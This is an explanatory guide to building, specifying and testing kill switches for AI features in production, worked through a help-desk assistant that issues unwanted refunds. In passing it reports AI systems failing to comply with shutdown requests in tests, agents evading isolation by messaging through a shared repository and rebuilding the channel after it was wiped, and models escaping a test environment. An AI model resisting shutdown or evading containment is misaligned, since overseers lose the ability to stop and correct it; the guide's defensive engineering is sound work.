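# Kill Switches for Deployed AI Features: How to Specify, Build, Document, Test and Verify an Off-Switch

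## What a kill switch for an AI feature is

A kill switch for an AI feature is a prepared control that stops the feature in production (the live system that customers use) without a new software release. An AI feature is any part of a product whose output or action depends on a machine-learning model, such as a summariser, a chat assistant, a scoring model, or an agent that acts on other systems through tools. The term predates such features. CloudBees, which sells software-delivery tools, defines it in its glossary entry *kill switch* as a toggle that turns off features in production without the need to roll back versions or write hotfixes. In *Can We Stop Malicious AI?*, Lee, Kim and Park (2026) trace the idea back further, to emergency-stop buttons and reactor scram rods. They define a kill switch as a safety device that immediately halts a running system, and they place the ability to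 halt in the environment around the system, outside the process being stopped.

Consider a company that sells help-desk software to three hundred online shops. The software includes a customer-support assistant. When a shopper writes in about a missing parcel, the assistant searches an index of the shop's documents (returns policy, delivery terms, product manuals) and sends what it finds to a large language model, along with standing instructions (the prompt). The shop's support staff then see a draft reply. The assistant can also issue refunds through a tool connected to the shop's payment account. The company wrote the code and the prompt but rents the model from a supplier.

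One night the assistant starts refunding orders that nobody has returned. The engineer on duty wants to stop it immediately and find out the cause afterwards.

### Three properties that stop the feature, and two that make it evidence

An operator has a kill switch for an AI feature if someone prepared the control in advance, if it works without a software release, and if using it has an effect people can observe.

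Without a prepared switch, she might revoke the access key that the company's servers use to call the model, which would probably stop the refunds. But the search box and the fraud check may use the same key, and nobody knows what the ticket screen does when the model doesn't respond. The practitioner's essay *Your AI Feature Needs a Kill Switch That Isn't a Deploy* (tianpan.co) describes a prepared kill switch as a small set of behaviours that the team sets up in advance, each behind its own flag. The first it lists is a fallback, which is what users get in place of the AI feature while it is off. For the shops, that could mean an empty reply box, a page of stock answers, and refunds that wait for a person.

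In a release, somebody changes the code, automatic tests run, and new copies of the program replace the old ones on every server. The same essay puts a standard rollback by this route at twenty to forty minutes from alarm to recovery. That is one engineer's estimate, not based on measurements, and times differ a good deal between companies. But even a fast release takes minutes, and the assistant keeps paying out until it finishes.

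The observable effect is the property that people most easily skip. A dashboard entry that reads "assistant: off" records the requested state, which is what the system is supposed to do. The effective state is what an observer finds the system doing. If the assistant is really off, calls to the model have dropped to zero, no new drafts appear, and the payment account receives no refund orders from the assistant. Homeland Security Newswire's *AI Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* describes a stand-down drill that checks this. An organisation tells an agent to stand down, then checks that it can no longer access systems and has stopped acting. The article's reasoning is that a convincing instruction to stop is worth little if the AI can keep using its tools. By that standard, adding "issue no more refunds" to the assistant's prompt is a poor kill switch, even though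 it is quick and needs no release. The model will probably comply most of the time, but it could still issue refunds. A refund tool that rejects every request from the assistant blocks them whether or not the model complies.

Those three properties are enough for the engineer, but people who were not there when the switch was used, or who work for another organization, need evidence that it works. The company provides that evidence by documenting the switch and testing it. The documentation should at least list what must stop once someone uses the switch, and state who may use it and what the fallback is. To test the switch, someone deliberately uses it on the live system in a drill and records what stopped and how long that took. Documentation and testing depend on each other. Without the written list, nobody would count it as a failure if a drill stopped the refunds while a nightly job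 kept sending tickets to the model. Until a drill has checked the list, it records only what the company intends.

Since July 2026, "kill switch" in politics has mostly meant a government power to order the shutdown of frontier models (the most capable general-purpose systems), rather than a way to turn off an AI feature. The AI Kill Switch Act would create such a power. The bill was still in a House committee in late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026) reports a similar proposal for California from a panel of experts convened by the governor.

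### Launch flags

A feature flag is a value that running software reads to decide whether to execute a piece of code. Launch flags and kill switches are both usually feature flags, so a team that has a launch flag can wrongly believe it has a kill switch. In *Feature Toggles (aka Feature Flags)*, Hodgson (2017) sorts flags by how long they live and how quickly their value has to change. Launch flags, which he calls release toggles, hide unfinished work. They should generally last no more than a week or two, and it is usually fine if changing one takes a new release. Kill switches are a kind of "ops toggle", a flag that operators use to control the live system. Operators must be able to change ops toggles extremely fast, and a few of these flags stay in place almost indefinitely.

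Suppose the help-desk company released its assistant behind a launch flag, first for 1% of the shops and then for all of them. Two weeks later, a developer rightly deletes the flag. Or the flag stays, but for a year nobody runs the product with it off, and another team builds a ticket summariser that never checks it. On the night of the refunds, the engineer either has no flag to turn off, or turns off one that hides the "draft reply" button and leaves the rest running.

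Hodgson's kill switches protect the rest of a site from a resource-intensive feature. His example is a recommendations panel that operators turn off when the site is under heavy load, and he recalls an online retailer that could turn off many non-critical features just before a popular product went on sale. An AI feature may also need to be turned off when the servers are running normally but the feature is doing the wrong thing.

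### Rollback, and why it is less dependable here

Rollback means returning an earlier version of the software to production. It works well for bad changes to ordinary web services, because the fault is usually in the new code and the previous version is known to work. The tianpan.co essay argues that this assumption fails for AI features. The assistant's behaviour depends on the code, the prompt, the model and the document index together, and each can change on its own schedule.

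| What changed before the refunds began | Does redeploying last week's code undo it? |
|---|---|
| The refund logic, in the code | Yes |
| The prompt, which the company keeps in a database so that non-programmers can edit it | No. The old code reads the new prompt |
| The document index, which a nightly job rebuilt from a damaged file | No. The old code searches the new index |
| The model, which the supplier updated under the same name | No, and the company may have no way to get the old one back |

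The essay adds that such failures show up in the quality of the output. The model's service still responds at normal speed, in the right format and with a success code, so the usual alarms don't go off or help identify which row of the table applies. A rollback assumes it is the first row. A kill switch requires no diagnosis, which seems a better argument for it than speed.

This is one practitioner's reasoning, and it applies less to a careful team. If the company stores its prompt and index under version numbers next to the code, and uses a fixed version of the model where the supplier offers one, most of those rows change to "yes". The last row depends on how long the supplier keeps the old version running. Rollback also gives the shops a working assistant again, which a kill switch cannot do. It makes sense to stop the feature first, then roll back if the cause is something a rollback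 can undo.

### Circuit breakers

An automatic circuit breaker is code that wraps calls to another service. *Circuit Breaker* (2014), an article on Martin Fowler's software-engineering site, describes a simple one that counts failed calls. When the count reaches a threshold, five in the example, the breaker trips, and every further call immediately returns an error without reaching the service. A more elaborate version lets one trial call through after a set interval and automatically resumes normal traffic if that call succeeds.

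This breaker does not stop the runaway refunds, because the model answers promptly, the payment system accepts the orders, and in the article's design each successful call resets the failure count to zero. The self-reset is also a problem. The article recommends that operations staff should be able to trip a breaker by hand, but if the engineer trips a self-resetting one, the trial call will succeed and the assistant will start running again.

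Hodgson calls long-lived ops toggles a "manually-managed Circuit Breaker", which roughly describes how a kill switch relates to a circuit breaker. The distinction between the two is not perfectly sharp. tianpan.co recommends that the kill switch trigger automatically when, for instance, the share of requests that the model refuses suddenly jumps, because the engineer on duty is the slowest part of the response. A kill switch with an automatic trigger like this is still a kill switch, provided the feature then stays off until a person decides to turn it back on.

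### Emergency stops on machines

A kill switch most closely resembles the red emergency stop button on a factory machine. ISO 13850, *Safety of machinery* (2015), defines the emergency stop as a function triggered by a single human action to avert or reduce hazards to people, machinery or work in progress. It must be available at all times and override every other function without impairing other protective ones, such as fire suppression. The stop holds until a person deliberately resets it, and the reset must not itself start the machine. Nearly all of this applies to software, including the requirement that the emergency stop complement other safeguards and not replace them, so a refund tool with a kill switch still needs an upper limit.

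The physical part applies less well to the assistant. A machine stands in one place, and ISO describes stopping it either by cutting power to the moving parts immediately or by slowing them under control and cutting power once they are still. The assistant runs as identical copies on many servers, with the model at one outside company and the payments at another. Cutting power to the company's own servers would take down the whole help desk, including the screen staff could use to answer shoppers themselves, so the kill switch has to turn off one function while the rest of the product keeps running.

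The standard requires designers to build the emergency stop so that the decision to press it "does not require the consideration of the resultant effects". In software, this is more of an ambition than a description. An engineer who knows that "off" leaves three hundred shops with a broken ticket screen will consider the effects, so she needs a fallback she trusts in order to act without deliberating.

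### Settings pages

A settings page, such as the AI controls in the Firefox browser, is a screen where a user or administrator states preferences that the software is expected to follow. When a shop's administrator unticks "AI replies", the page stores a requested state. Code that the administrator cannot see determines whether the assistant stops reading that shop's tickets or only stops displaying drafts. A settings page may be the front end of a real kill switch, but the administrator cannot tell from the screen.

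### Whose switch it is

The help-desk company needs an operator's switch, which stops the assistant for everyone and exists to end an incident. A shop needs a customer's switch, which stops the assistant for that shop alone, perhaps because its lawyers have doubts or its staff dislike the drafts. An individual support agent may want a user's switch, which stops it on a single screen. The customer's and user's switches resemble what Hodgson calls permissioning toggles, which can stay in place for years and which the software has to evaluate for each request, since the result depends on who is making the request.

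The safe way to combine the switches is with a logical "and", so that the assistant runs for a given person only if the operator's switch, the shop's switch and that person's switch are all on. No shop can then turn the assistant back on in the middle of an incident, and a shop that had opted out stays out when the company restores the feature afterward. Keeping those opt-outs is easier to get wrong, because a hurried engineer who sets every switch to "on" will overwrite the choices of shops and individuals.

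The operator can also use a narrower switch. If a damaged index affects one shop, turning off the assistant for the other 299 does harm for no gain. tianpan.co claims that most real incidents call for this narrower kind, but gives no count of incidents to support that. *AI Kill Switches* (Ji, Feldgoise, Miller and colleagues, 2026), written for policymakers about much larger systems, describes the same trade-off: the broader the intervention, the more collateral disruption it may cause. It also notes that whoever has technical control of a switch need not be the developer or owner of the technology. The help-desk company, for example, can stop calling its supplier's model but cannot turn the model off.

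### Who relies on it

The on-call engineer, who answers alarms during her shift, relies on the switch most directly. She needs to be able to find it half-awake and to know that she may use it. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) argues that a switch is a technical artefact while stopping is an institutional practice, and uses the escalator as the simplest case. In February 2026 a man fell at the foot of an escalator in a station near Boston, became caught in the steps, and died ten days later. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button, which anyone present had the authority to use.

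Perez also had two language models code some 1,400 incidents of AI harm, and found no stop in roughly 80% of the 1,213 retained for analysis. Where a stop was possible but absent, the missing element was mostly legal or institutional for informational and economic harms, and mostly technical capacity for agents and physical harms. Judgements about what someone could have stopped are uncertain, and more so when language models make them, so this split deserves more weight than the percentage. The support assistant's misleading drafts fall on the legal or institutional side, and its refund tool falls on the technical side. Its engineer needs a switch that can disable the tool and standing permission to use it at any hour.

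The customer administrator, who manages the software for one of the shops, can use her own switch but cannot see how the system responds. If a shopper asks whether a model still reads their messages, she has to rely on the company's word or on some check of her own. An auditor arrives months later and sees only records, so the auditor may have to treat a switch that nobody documented or tested as if it didn't exist.

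A regulator asks whether the company can stop the system as the law requires, but the law may not give the regulator much detail to check against. The European Union's AI Act, as Perez quotes it, requires that people be able to bring high-risk systems to a halt in a safe state through "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure". Perez complains that such provisions rarely specify who may stop the system, when, or what counts as a safe state.

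## Deciding what "off" must mean

The off state is a written list of what must not happen after someone uses the switch. The switch's purpose determines whether the help-desk company's list should include the nightly job that sends tickets to the model. The job could keep running if the company only has to end the runaway refunds, but it has to stop if the company has promised a shop's lawyers that no model reads messages from the shop's customers while the assistant is off. The company should settle such questions long before an incident, and can do so in five steps.

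### Step 1: list every part of the feature

A good way to find the parts is to trace one ticket through the software, then check what runs or stays stored when no ticket arrives. Tracing the ticket shows the visible interface (the draft panel and its button), the request path (the code that carries the message from the screen and adds the prompt), the model call, the retrieval index that holds the shop's documents, and the credential for the refund tool. It also shows the outside supplier, which runs the model and may keep copies of what it receives. The second check finds background jobs, such as the nightly index rebuild, and stored memory, such as notes on shoppers that the assistant keeps between conversations.

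The list has to go further for a feature that can act. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) uses "carrier" for anything that can preserve, pass on or exercise an agent's authority. Its examples make a useful checklist: child processes, delegated credentials, queued messages, timers, reservations, records of failed calls awaiting a retry, and webhooks (addresses that an outside service calls when something happens).

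The company should also list whatever reads the assistant's output. *Airlock* (Zhan, Forough and colleagues, 2026) describes a test on a smart-home service in which a planning agent gave a household assistant a faulty schedule. When the alarm came fifteen seconds after the assistant had started work, blocking the schedule at its source still let through an average of thirteen wrong lamp commands per run, as many as with no intervention, because the assistant had already read the schedule into its memory. Blocking every device command protected the lamp but also stopped an unrelated automation program that had never seen the schedule. These are averages over five runs, from researchers testing their own system against alternatives, but the mechanism is simple enough to expect elsewhere. If the help-desk company's ticket summariser has read a draft that promises a refund, the summary may repeat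 the promise long after the assistant is off.

### Step 2: decide how far off each part must go

For each part, the company decides what must stop and what may go on. "Off" can mean at least five different things here.

The shallowest form of "off" hides the feature from view. The button and the draft panel disappear, but nothing else has to change. If the software drafts a reply as soon as a ticket arrives, every message still goes to the model, the supplier still charges for it, and the refund tool still works. Hiding is enough when the complaint is about what appears on the screen, such as staff finding the drafts distracting.

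When a feature is not invoked, tickets still arrive but no code calls the model for a reply, so there are no new drafts or refund decisions. Other code may still use the same text. The nightly job, for instance, sends passages to the supplier and gets back embeddings, which are lists of numbers that let software find passages with similar meanings. Another job might send last week's tickets to a model that grades the drafts.

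"No data sent" also covers those jobs. Nothing from the tickets or the shop's documents goes to the supplier by any route, including an error report that quotes a shopper's message. The lawyers probably mean this. It does not bring back text the supplier already holds, and it works only if the company has found every route.

Once the company has revoked access, a forgotten route matters less, because the supplier rejects the assistant's key and the payment account rejects its orders, whichever piece of code tries to use them. The software, index and memory stay in place. Some authority may also survive. Zhu and Wang point out that revoking one token does not determine what happens to credentials derived from it, permissions that other systems have cached, or work that a service has already accepted.

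At the deepest level, the company removes the software or the model. It deletes the code, the index and the memory, along with the model file if the model runs on the company's own servers or on a user's device. Backups and the supplier's copies can survive removal. Removal is a bad choice during an incident, because it destroys evidence and leaves nothing to turn back on. It makes more sense for a customer who is leaving for good, or for someone who wants to free up disk space on a laptop.

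A deeper "off" does not include the shallower ones. If the company revokes the key but leaves the button in place, staff will get errors when they press it. The company therefore has to choose a depth for each part. A single depth for the whole feature will usually be too shallow for the refund credential or too deep for the index. A stop request that the model itself must obey is not a kill switch at any depth, because models under test have not always complied (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, *ShutdownMod*, 2026).

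### Step 3: settle the work already under way

When the engineer uses the switch, some work is already under way. The model is halfway through a draft, the program has prepared a refund but not sent it, the payment company is processing another, and the index rebuild is two-thirds done. The company decides in advance whether to let each kind of work finish, cancel it, or hold it for a person.

*Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) provides a good dividing line, the commit point, after which a tool can no longer undo its action by itself. A tool reaches this point when it hands an email over for delivery, for example, or sends the request that captures a payment. The switch should block any action that has not reached the commit point. After that, the company can only record the action and repair the damage.

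An off-switch specified only as "cancel all runs" may not stop actions already under way. Khan tested cancellation in six widely used agent frameworks, using small programs that involved no model. In every framework, there was at least one setup in which a tool's action took effect after the run had been reported to the calling program as cancelled. In the five Python frameworks, this happened when the tool ran on a separate worker thread. Three of those five cancelled cleanly when the same tool was written as asynchronous code, but the one JavaScript framework failed even with asynchronous code. Deadlines were also unreliable. In three frameworks, an action could take effect after the caller had received a timeout, and in a fourth, the caller had to wait past the deadline and the action still took effect.

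These programs show that the gap exists, not how often it matters in production. Khan also distributes a tool for closing it. But the official documentation also supports the finding that the gap exists. Zhan and colleagues surveyed what agent software offers operators who want to stop work. Under A2A, a protocol for passing tasks between agents, the receiving side tries to cancel the task, "but success is not guaranteed". Under the Model Context Protocol, which connects models to tools, the side that receives a cancellation "is not obligated to actually stop the work".

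The specification should therefore define "off" at the point where the action takes effect. For example, the wording "The payment account accepts no refund order from the assistant" covers runs that were cancelled, timed out or unknown to anyone.

Holding work has its own risk, because resuming it can repeat actions already taken. Khan found that in both the Python and JavaScript versions of LangGraph, a step that acted before pausing for approval restarted from the beginning when it resumed, and so acted twice. A company that holds half-finished refund runs overnight could refund some shoppers twice when it resumes them in the morning. Discarding those runs and having staff reopen the tickets is slower but safer, unless the payment company reliably recognises repeated refund requests.

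### Where to stop an agent

The refund tool makes the assistant an agent. Perez separates the model from the program that runs it. The model can only produce a request to send an email, and the program, which has access to the email account, sends the email. The two usually run on different firms' servers, which is one reason that stopping an agent in one place leaves part of it running elsewhere. Perez lists six places where someone can interrupt a running agent.

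| Site | Who typically controls it | What a stop there can leave going |
|---|---|---|
| The model's output | Model provider | The program may still carry out instructions it has already received |
| Interfaces to tools and services | Deployer (the organisation that puts the system to use) | The program may retry, use another tool or find another route |
| The program's server | Deployer or cloud operator | Someone or something can start the program elsewhere, and the model still serves other callers |
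| The model's servers | Model provider | The program keeps running, with tool calls already issued |
| The computing hardware | Chip maker or regulator | Chips already in use, since export controls govern who acquires them and not how they run |
| The power supply | Utility or data centre | Effects on outside systems remain, and the cut may corrupt the logs |

The help-desk company controls the tool interfaces and, together with its cloud provider, the program's server. It needs to act at both sites. If it stops only the program, refund orders waiting in a queue may still go through. If it blocks only the refund tool, the assistant may issue store credit instead, or keep telling shoppers that their money is on its way. The company probably doesn't need the other four sites, because once it has stopped the program and blocked its orders at the tools, the supplier's model can go on answering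 other customers without affecting the shops.

Perez's list is not exhaustive, and Perez gives an exception. In July 2026, agents that were supposed to work in isolation during an OpenAI security evaluation exchanged messages through a shared software repository. That channel was itself a place to intervene. But according to Zhan and colleagues, halting the experiments and wiping the repository did not end the activity, and newly started agents had built another message board within two days. For a product with stored memory, this suggests that erasing what the agents wrote is not enough if the next run can write it again.

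### Child tasks, schedules and effects that remain

An agent can delegate work to another agent, schedule an action for tomorrow, or launch a program that keeps running without it. *Safe AI Evaluation* (Lu, 2026) describes a coordinated shutdown that stops this work along with the agent. The surrounding system records every task each agent starts or delegates, including schedules and permissions, in a place the agents cannot alter. A shutdown controller uses that record to cancel running and pending tasks, disable schedules and revoke access. It also disables saved instructions and changed configurations that could restart the work. A separate check then looks for anything still running.

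The order of shutdown steps matters because stopping an agent can trigger another task. Lu gives the example of a program that begins a task when it stops receiving a regular signal from the agent. The controller has to disable that task before stopping the agent. If the agent runs a service that must continue, a trusted replacement has to take over before the agent stops.

Lu writes about test environments, where the operator controls the surroundings and can record what agents start. A company whose agent works through outside services will have gaps in its records. Lu notes that such gaps may force the operator to stop unrelated tasks too, because nobody can tell which ones belong to the agent.

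Zhu and Wang construct a case in which a stop fails despite every local sign of success. An agent has put a message in a durable queue and made a reservation with an outside provider. The controller receives confirmation of the cancellation, revokes the agent's token and detects that its process has exited. However, a remote worker can still pick up the message and turn the reservation into a real action. Shutting down the worker would also be wrong, because it does other work under a second authorisation that remains valid.

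The help-desk company could easily have a worker like this, one that sends both the assistant's refunds and those that staff approve by hand. "Off" must then mean that refunds authorised by the assistant stop and refunds authorised by a person continue. In Zhu and Wang's tests, which used no real outside providers, an already scheduled action still went through in two runs that only cancelled the task and one that only withdrew the authorisation. The action was refused in two runs that withdrew the authorisation and also placed a barrier at the receiving end. This is a small check of a design, but it supports blocking refunds at the payment account.

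Stopping the agent at any site does not undo what it has already done. Perez names messages sent, orders and payments placed, calendar and database entries, and records already changed, some of which may be in the deployer's own systems. The off state therefore needs an accompanying list of effects that someone must find and repair. For the shops, this list would include refunds already paid, emails that promised money, and parcels that the stock records now wrongly show as returned. The EU AI Act does not define its term "safe state", so a company has to decide for itself what to preserve and what to repair.

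### Step 4: choose the fallback

tianpan.co recommends replacing the AI output with an ordinary, predictable response, so that users notice a simpler feature and not a broken one. Keyword search can replace search based on embeddings, a rule-based draft can replace a generated one, and a fixed page of answers can replace a chat. The essay also advises a separate switch and fallback for each operation (chat, background summaries, autocomplete, search), since they share infrastructure but fail independently. That reasoning holds for the assistant, whose drafts and refunds clearly need different substitutes.

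A fallback must not depend on the part that has failed. Stock answers retrieved through a damaged index will be wrong too. A second supplier's model is a weak fallback because it would receive the same bad prompt and documents, and an AI feature would still be running. If refunds wait for a person, the company should estimate how many will pile up overnight across three hundred shops and decide who will clear them.

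Some features make decisions that still have to be made when the feature is off. When a model that scores payments for fraud is off, the company must either let all payments through or hold them all, unless it has kept some simple rules, such as a limit on the amount. Each option hurts different people, so someone with authority over the business should choose in advance rather than leave the choice to an engineer during an incident.

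Khan gives a reason not to leave a misbehaving assistant on and rely on an agent framework's approval feature to hold each refund. In all five frameworks that offered approval before an action, a request for approval paused only its own branch of the work, and another action in the same step could go ahead. The email announcing a refund could go out while the refund was still waiting for approval. Khan found that models seldom produced such combinations, in at most 14% of runs for any one model across a set of tasks written to allow them, and that on more natural customer-service tasks they made changes one at a time. The approval feature may be good enough for everyday use, but as a fallback for an assistant that is already misbehaving, it depends too much on the model continuing to avoid these combinations.

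### Step 5: write lines that an observation could contradict

"The assistant is disabled" is a poor specification of an off state, because people can disagree about what would make it false. Khan gives requirements for a stop that each have a yes-or-no answer for any recorded run. For example, a rejected action must never execute, and once the caller has seen the stop, no further action from that run may take effect.

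For the assistant, a line in this form might read, "Starting two minutes after someone uses the switch, the payment account's log contains no new refund orders under the assistant's credential." This names the event, the place to look and the start time, and a single log entry could prove it false. The two minutes are an example; the right figure depends on how the company builds the switch. The functions that may continue need similar lines, such as "A member of the support staff can open any ticket and send a reply." Without them, a switch that took down the whole help desk would satisfy every line.

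Some lines will cover places the company cannot see, such as a queue inside the supplier's systems. Zhu and Wang give a stop three possible results: complete, not complete and indeterminate. They never count missing evidence or an expired timer as complete. The company can follow the same rule and mark such a line "unknown" until it finds a way to check it.

### The support assistant, part by part

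The table below is a first draft of the off state the company would want from the operator's switch on the night of the refunds. Each line applies after the time allowed for the switch to take effect.

| Part | Depth | What must stop | What may go on, and what happens to work under way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft panel and button | Hidden from view | No ticket screen shows a draft or offers one | Staff type replies or use the page of stock answers |
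| Request path | Not invoked | No ticket starts an assistant run | Tickets still arrive and reach the right team. Runs under way take no further step |
| Model call | Not invoked | The log of outgoing requests shows no new model call from the assistant | The search box and fraud check still call their models. The program discards half-written drafts |
| Background jobs | No data sent | No assistant job sends ticket or document text to the supplier | Backups and billing continue. An unfinished index rebuild stops, and the old index stays in place |
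| Retrieval index | Not invoked | The assistant makes no query to the index, and no job overwrites it | Engineers examine a copy to look for the fault |
| Stored memory | Not invoked | No run reads or adds to the assistant's notes on shoppers | The notes stay in place for the investigation |
| Refund credential | Access revoked | The payment account accepts no new order under this credential | Staff issue refunds under their own names. Someone lists the orders accepted before the stop, for repair |
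| Outside supplier | Access revoked | The supplier rejects every request made with the assistant's key | Other features use other keys. The program discards late replies, and text already sent stays with the supplier |

The company can meet the requirement in the last line only if the assistant has its own key. If the assistant shares a key with the fraud check, the company will have to separate them first, and it is much better to discover this while writing the table than during an incident.

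No part in the table needs removal, because the company wants the evidence and expects to turn the assistant back on. A shop that opts out permanently would need a different table with the same parts. The request path, the model call and the background jobs would all move to "no data sent" for that shop alone, and it could reasonably ask the company to delete the shop's index and the notes on its customers. Text the supplier already holds would need a separate deletion request, which no switch in the help-desk software can carry out.

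## Building the switch so that it acts in time

The help-desk company allows the assistant at most two minutes to stop ordering refunds after someone uses the switch. Whether the switch can meet that limit depends on where the software stores the switch's value, how a change reaches the running copies, and which code blocks the refund.

### What a minute costs

A simple formula estimates the damage done before a feature stops:

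harmful outputs = request rate × harmful share × (detection time + decision time + propagation time)

Detection time runs from the first bad output until a person notices it or an alarm goes off. Decision time runs from then until someone uses the switch. Propagation time runs from then until the switch takes effect in every running copy of the feature.

Suppose the assistant handles 200 requests a minute across all the shops and 2% of its answers are harmful, or four a minute. The alarm goes off after 10 minutes, the engineer needs 5 minutes to log in and decide, and the switch takes 1 minute to reach every server. The shops get 4 × 16 = 64 harmful answers. Without a switch, she would need a release that takes 45 minutes, and the shops would get 4 × 60 = 240 harmful answers.

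Of those 64 answers, 40 occur during detection, 20 during the decision and only 4 during propagation. A team that already has a one-minute switch therefore gains much more from noticing trouble sooner than from making the switch faster. According to tianpan.co, even a great team rarely gets from detection to a changed flag in under five minutes, though this is again one engineer's estimate. An automatic trigger would prevent most of the 20 answers that occur during the decision. For detection, the essay suggests running a fixed set of fifty to a few hundred test cases against the live feature every five or ten minutes. Even then, a fault that begins just after one run goes unnoticed until the next.

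A Google Cloud incident report (2026) describes a configuration change that disrupted the safety filter supporting all of Google's Gemini models on 27 February 2026. Customers began to see errors at 04:37 Pacific time. An automatic alert reached engineers 17 minutes later, at 04:54, and a rollback had fully restored service by 06:35, 101 minutes after the alert. The failures were error codes, which monitoring catches more easily than a bad draft.

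The formula assumes that the request rate and the harmful share stay constant, and it gives a clumsy sentence the same weight as a wrongly paid refund. Nobody knows the harmful share during an incident, so the formula is more useful beforehand, for comparing designs.

### From the button to the running copies

Someone with permission has to send the signal. Many companies require a second person to approve any change to the live system. That is sensible for turning the assistant on, but waiting for approval at night is dangerous when the assistant needs to be turned off. The flag system should let a single on-call engineer turn the assistant off, and it should record who did.

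A switch may have more than two positions. Pan's essay *The Kill Switch Nobody Wired Because the Feature Never Failed*, also on tianpan.co, lists five: normal operation, a smaller and more conservative model, a mode in which the feature declines more often, a fixed response written in advance, and off. A model still runs in the first three, so an engineer who needs the off state has to choose one of the last two. The fixed response counts as off only if the code also skips the model call.

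Her choice goes into a flag service or a configuration database, outside the assistant's program. The servers do not usually read that store for every ticket, because the extra network call would slow each request. Instead, each running copy of the program keeps the value in memory and needs some way to update it when the stored value changes.

With push, the flag service holds a connection open to every copy and sends the new value immediately. The change arrives within seconds unless a connection has silently dropped, so a push system also needs a periodic check for missed changes.

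With polling, each copy checks the switch's current value at fixed intervals. If the interval is five minutes, a copy can go on running the assistant for up to five minutes after the engineer uses the switch, and for 2.5 minutes on average. If the copies poll at scattered times, at four harmful answers a minute the expected damage is about 4 × 2.5 = 10 harmful answers. But the last copy may stop only after nearly five minutes, which would break the company's two-minute limit. If the copies poll a cache that refreshes once a minute, the worst case rises to six minutes.

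Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic between websites and their visitors, has a system of this kind. Its *Code Orange* (2025) reports that a configuration change reaches 90% of its servers within seconds, though propagation time as defined here also includes the slowest tenth. Mistakes spread just as quickly, and Cloudflare blames instantaneous configuration changes for its outages of 18 November and 5 December 2025. It decided to release configuration in stages, with automatic checks between them, as it already did with software. *Code Orange* (2026) announced the programme's completion on 1 May 2026.

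A company that copies this policy has to decide how to roll out its kill switches, since a switch that spreads region by region is slow by design. The reasonable choice is a faster rollout for values that can only turn something off. This is safe only if the code that runs when the feature is off works, so the company has to run that code regularly.

### Google Cloud's red button

On 12 June 2025, Google used a prepared switch that took about half an hour to act. The switch belonged to Service Control, the program that checks whether each request to Google's cloud services is authorised and within its quota. Service Control isn't an AI feature, but the example is useful because Google published the timings. Ventrata, an affected customer, reproduces Google's report in full on its status page, *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025).

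On 29 May, Google added code for extra quota checks, along with a "red button" to turn that code off. The region-by-region rollout caused no trouble because the faulty part ran only when a certain kind of policy change arrived. On 12 June, at about 10:45 Pacific time, such a change arrived with blank fields. The data spread worldwide within seconds, and Service Control crashed in every region.

| Time since the start | What had happened |
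|---|---|
| Within 2 minutes | Engineers were working on the incident |
| Within 10 minutes | They had found the cause and were putting the red button in place |
| About 25 minutes | The red button was ready to roll out |
| Within 40 minutes | The rollout was complete, and recovery had begun in the smaller regions |
| Up to about 2 hours 40 minutes | The region us-central1 had fully recovered |

The engineers acted quickly, but their change was slow to propagate. At four harmful answers a minute, the assistant would give 160 in 40 minutes.

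Google does not explain the delay. The phrase "ready to roll out" suggests that using the button meant preparing and distributing a change. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the GCP public incident write-up* (2025) describes the arrangement as puzzling, since such buttons are normally built on feature flags and Google says this code had no flag. Congdon (2025), in *When Red Buttons Arent Enough*, suspects that the team relied on the button as its safety plan and may have expected it to work faster. He concludes that kill switches are necessary but not sufficient, and that nothing replaces releasing new code gradually. Google likewise promised to put every change to critical programs behind a flag that is off by default.

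Some of the delay came after the switch had taken effect. In the larger regions, the restarting copies of Service Control all contacted the same database at once and overloaded it, because Google had not programmed them to wait a random and growing interval between attempts. A flag service can fail in the same way, when the engineer most needs it, if thousands of servers reconnect together.

### Four places to refuse a request

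The enforcement point is the place where the system refuses a request while the switch is off. The help-desk company could put it in its own application or at the gateway, a program the company runs to pass every model call from its software to the model supplier. It could also revoke the credentials the assistant uses or, if it ran the model on its own machines, set the inference capacity (the number of machines answering requests) to zero.

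| Enforcement point | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Flag in the application | Can target one shop or one function, and can bring up the fallback | Stops only the code that reads it |
| Block at the gateway | Covers forgotten jobs too, and leaves one log of refused calls | Misses any program with its own route to the supplier |
| Revoked credentials | Stops code the company doesn't know about | Also stops every other feature that uses the same key |
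| Inference capacity set to zero | Leaves no model to answer, whoever asks | Unavailable for a rented model, and slow to reverse |

The flag should come first, because only the application can show staff an empty reply box and a page of stock answers. But a flag stops only the code that checks it, so the ticket summariser that another team built without that check will keep running. *The AI Kill Switch you actually need* (Casalboni, 2026), a post for a company that sells feature-flag software, concedes that a flag would not have stopped the OpenAI models that broke out of a test environment in July 2026 and into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. This admission is more credible than the rest of the sales pitch because it runs against the vendor's interest.

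A switch in the gateway stops the summariser and the nightly job, provided neither has a direct connection to the model. It can't stop a refund that the assistant has already ordered, because that order goes to the payment company and not to the model. The gateway also makes every AI feature depend on one component. When Google's safety filter, which was in a similar position, failed in February 2026, customers saw errors from every Gemini version and from Google products built on them.

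Revoking the refund credential is the surest way to stop the payments, but the company should check in advance how long the account keeps accepting a revoked credential. The company also has to issue and install a new credential before the assistant can pay refunds again, which is inconvenient but helps prevent an accidental restart.

Setting capacity to zero is the bluntest of the four methods. Calling programs may treat the missing model as a temporary overload and keep retrying. Automatic scaling software may also respond to the waiting requests by starting new machines, so the operator has to set both the current and maximum number of machines to zero.

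On the night of the refunds, the engineer should turn off the flag and revoke the refund credential straight away. If the outgoing log still shows model calls from the assistant a few minutes later, she can add a block at the gateway.

### A second path that does not need the application

The company needs at least one of these controls to work while its own software is failing. Cloudflare's outage of 18 November 2025 shows how a fault in one AI feature can disable the tools people would use to deal with it.

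Cloudflare sells a service that detects bots. A machine-learning model scores each request, and website owners use the scores to decide which requests to allow. The model reads a file that lists the traits it should weigh, and Cloudflare regenerated that file every five minutes. *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025* (Prince, 2025) reports that a change to database permissions filled the file with duplicate entries. The software normally used about 60 traits, but the duplicates pushed the file over its limit of 200, and the program that routes customers' traffic crashed.

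| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:05 | Cloudflare changes the database permissions |
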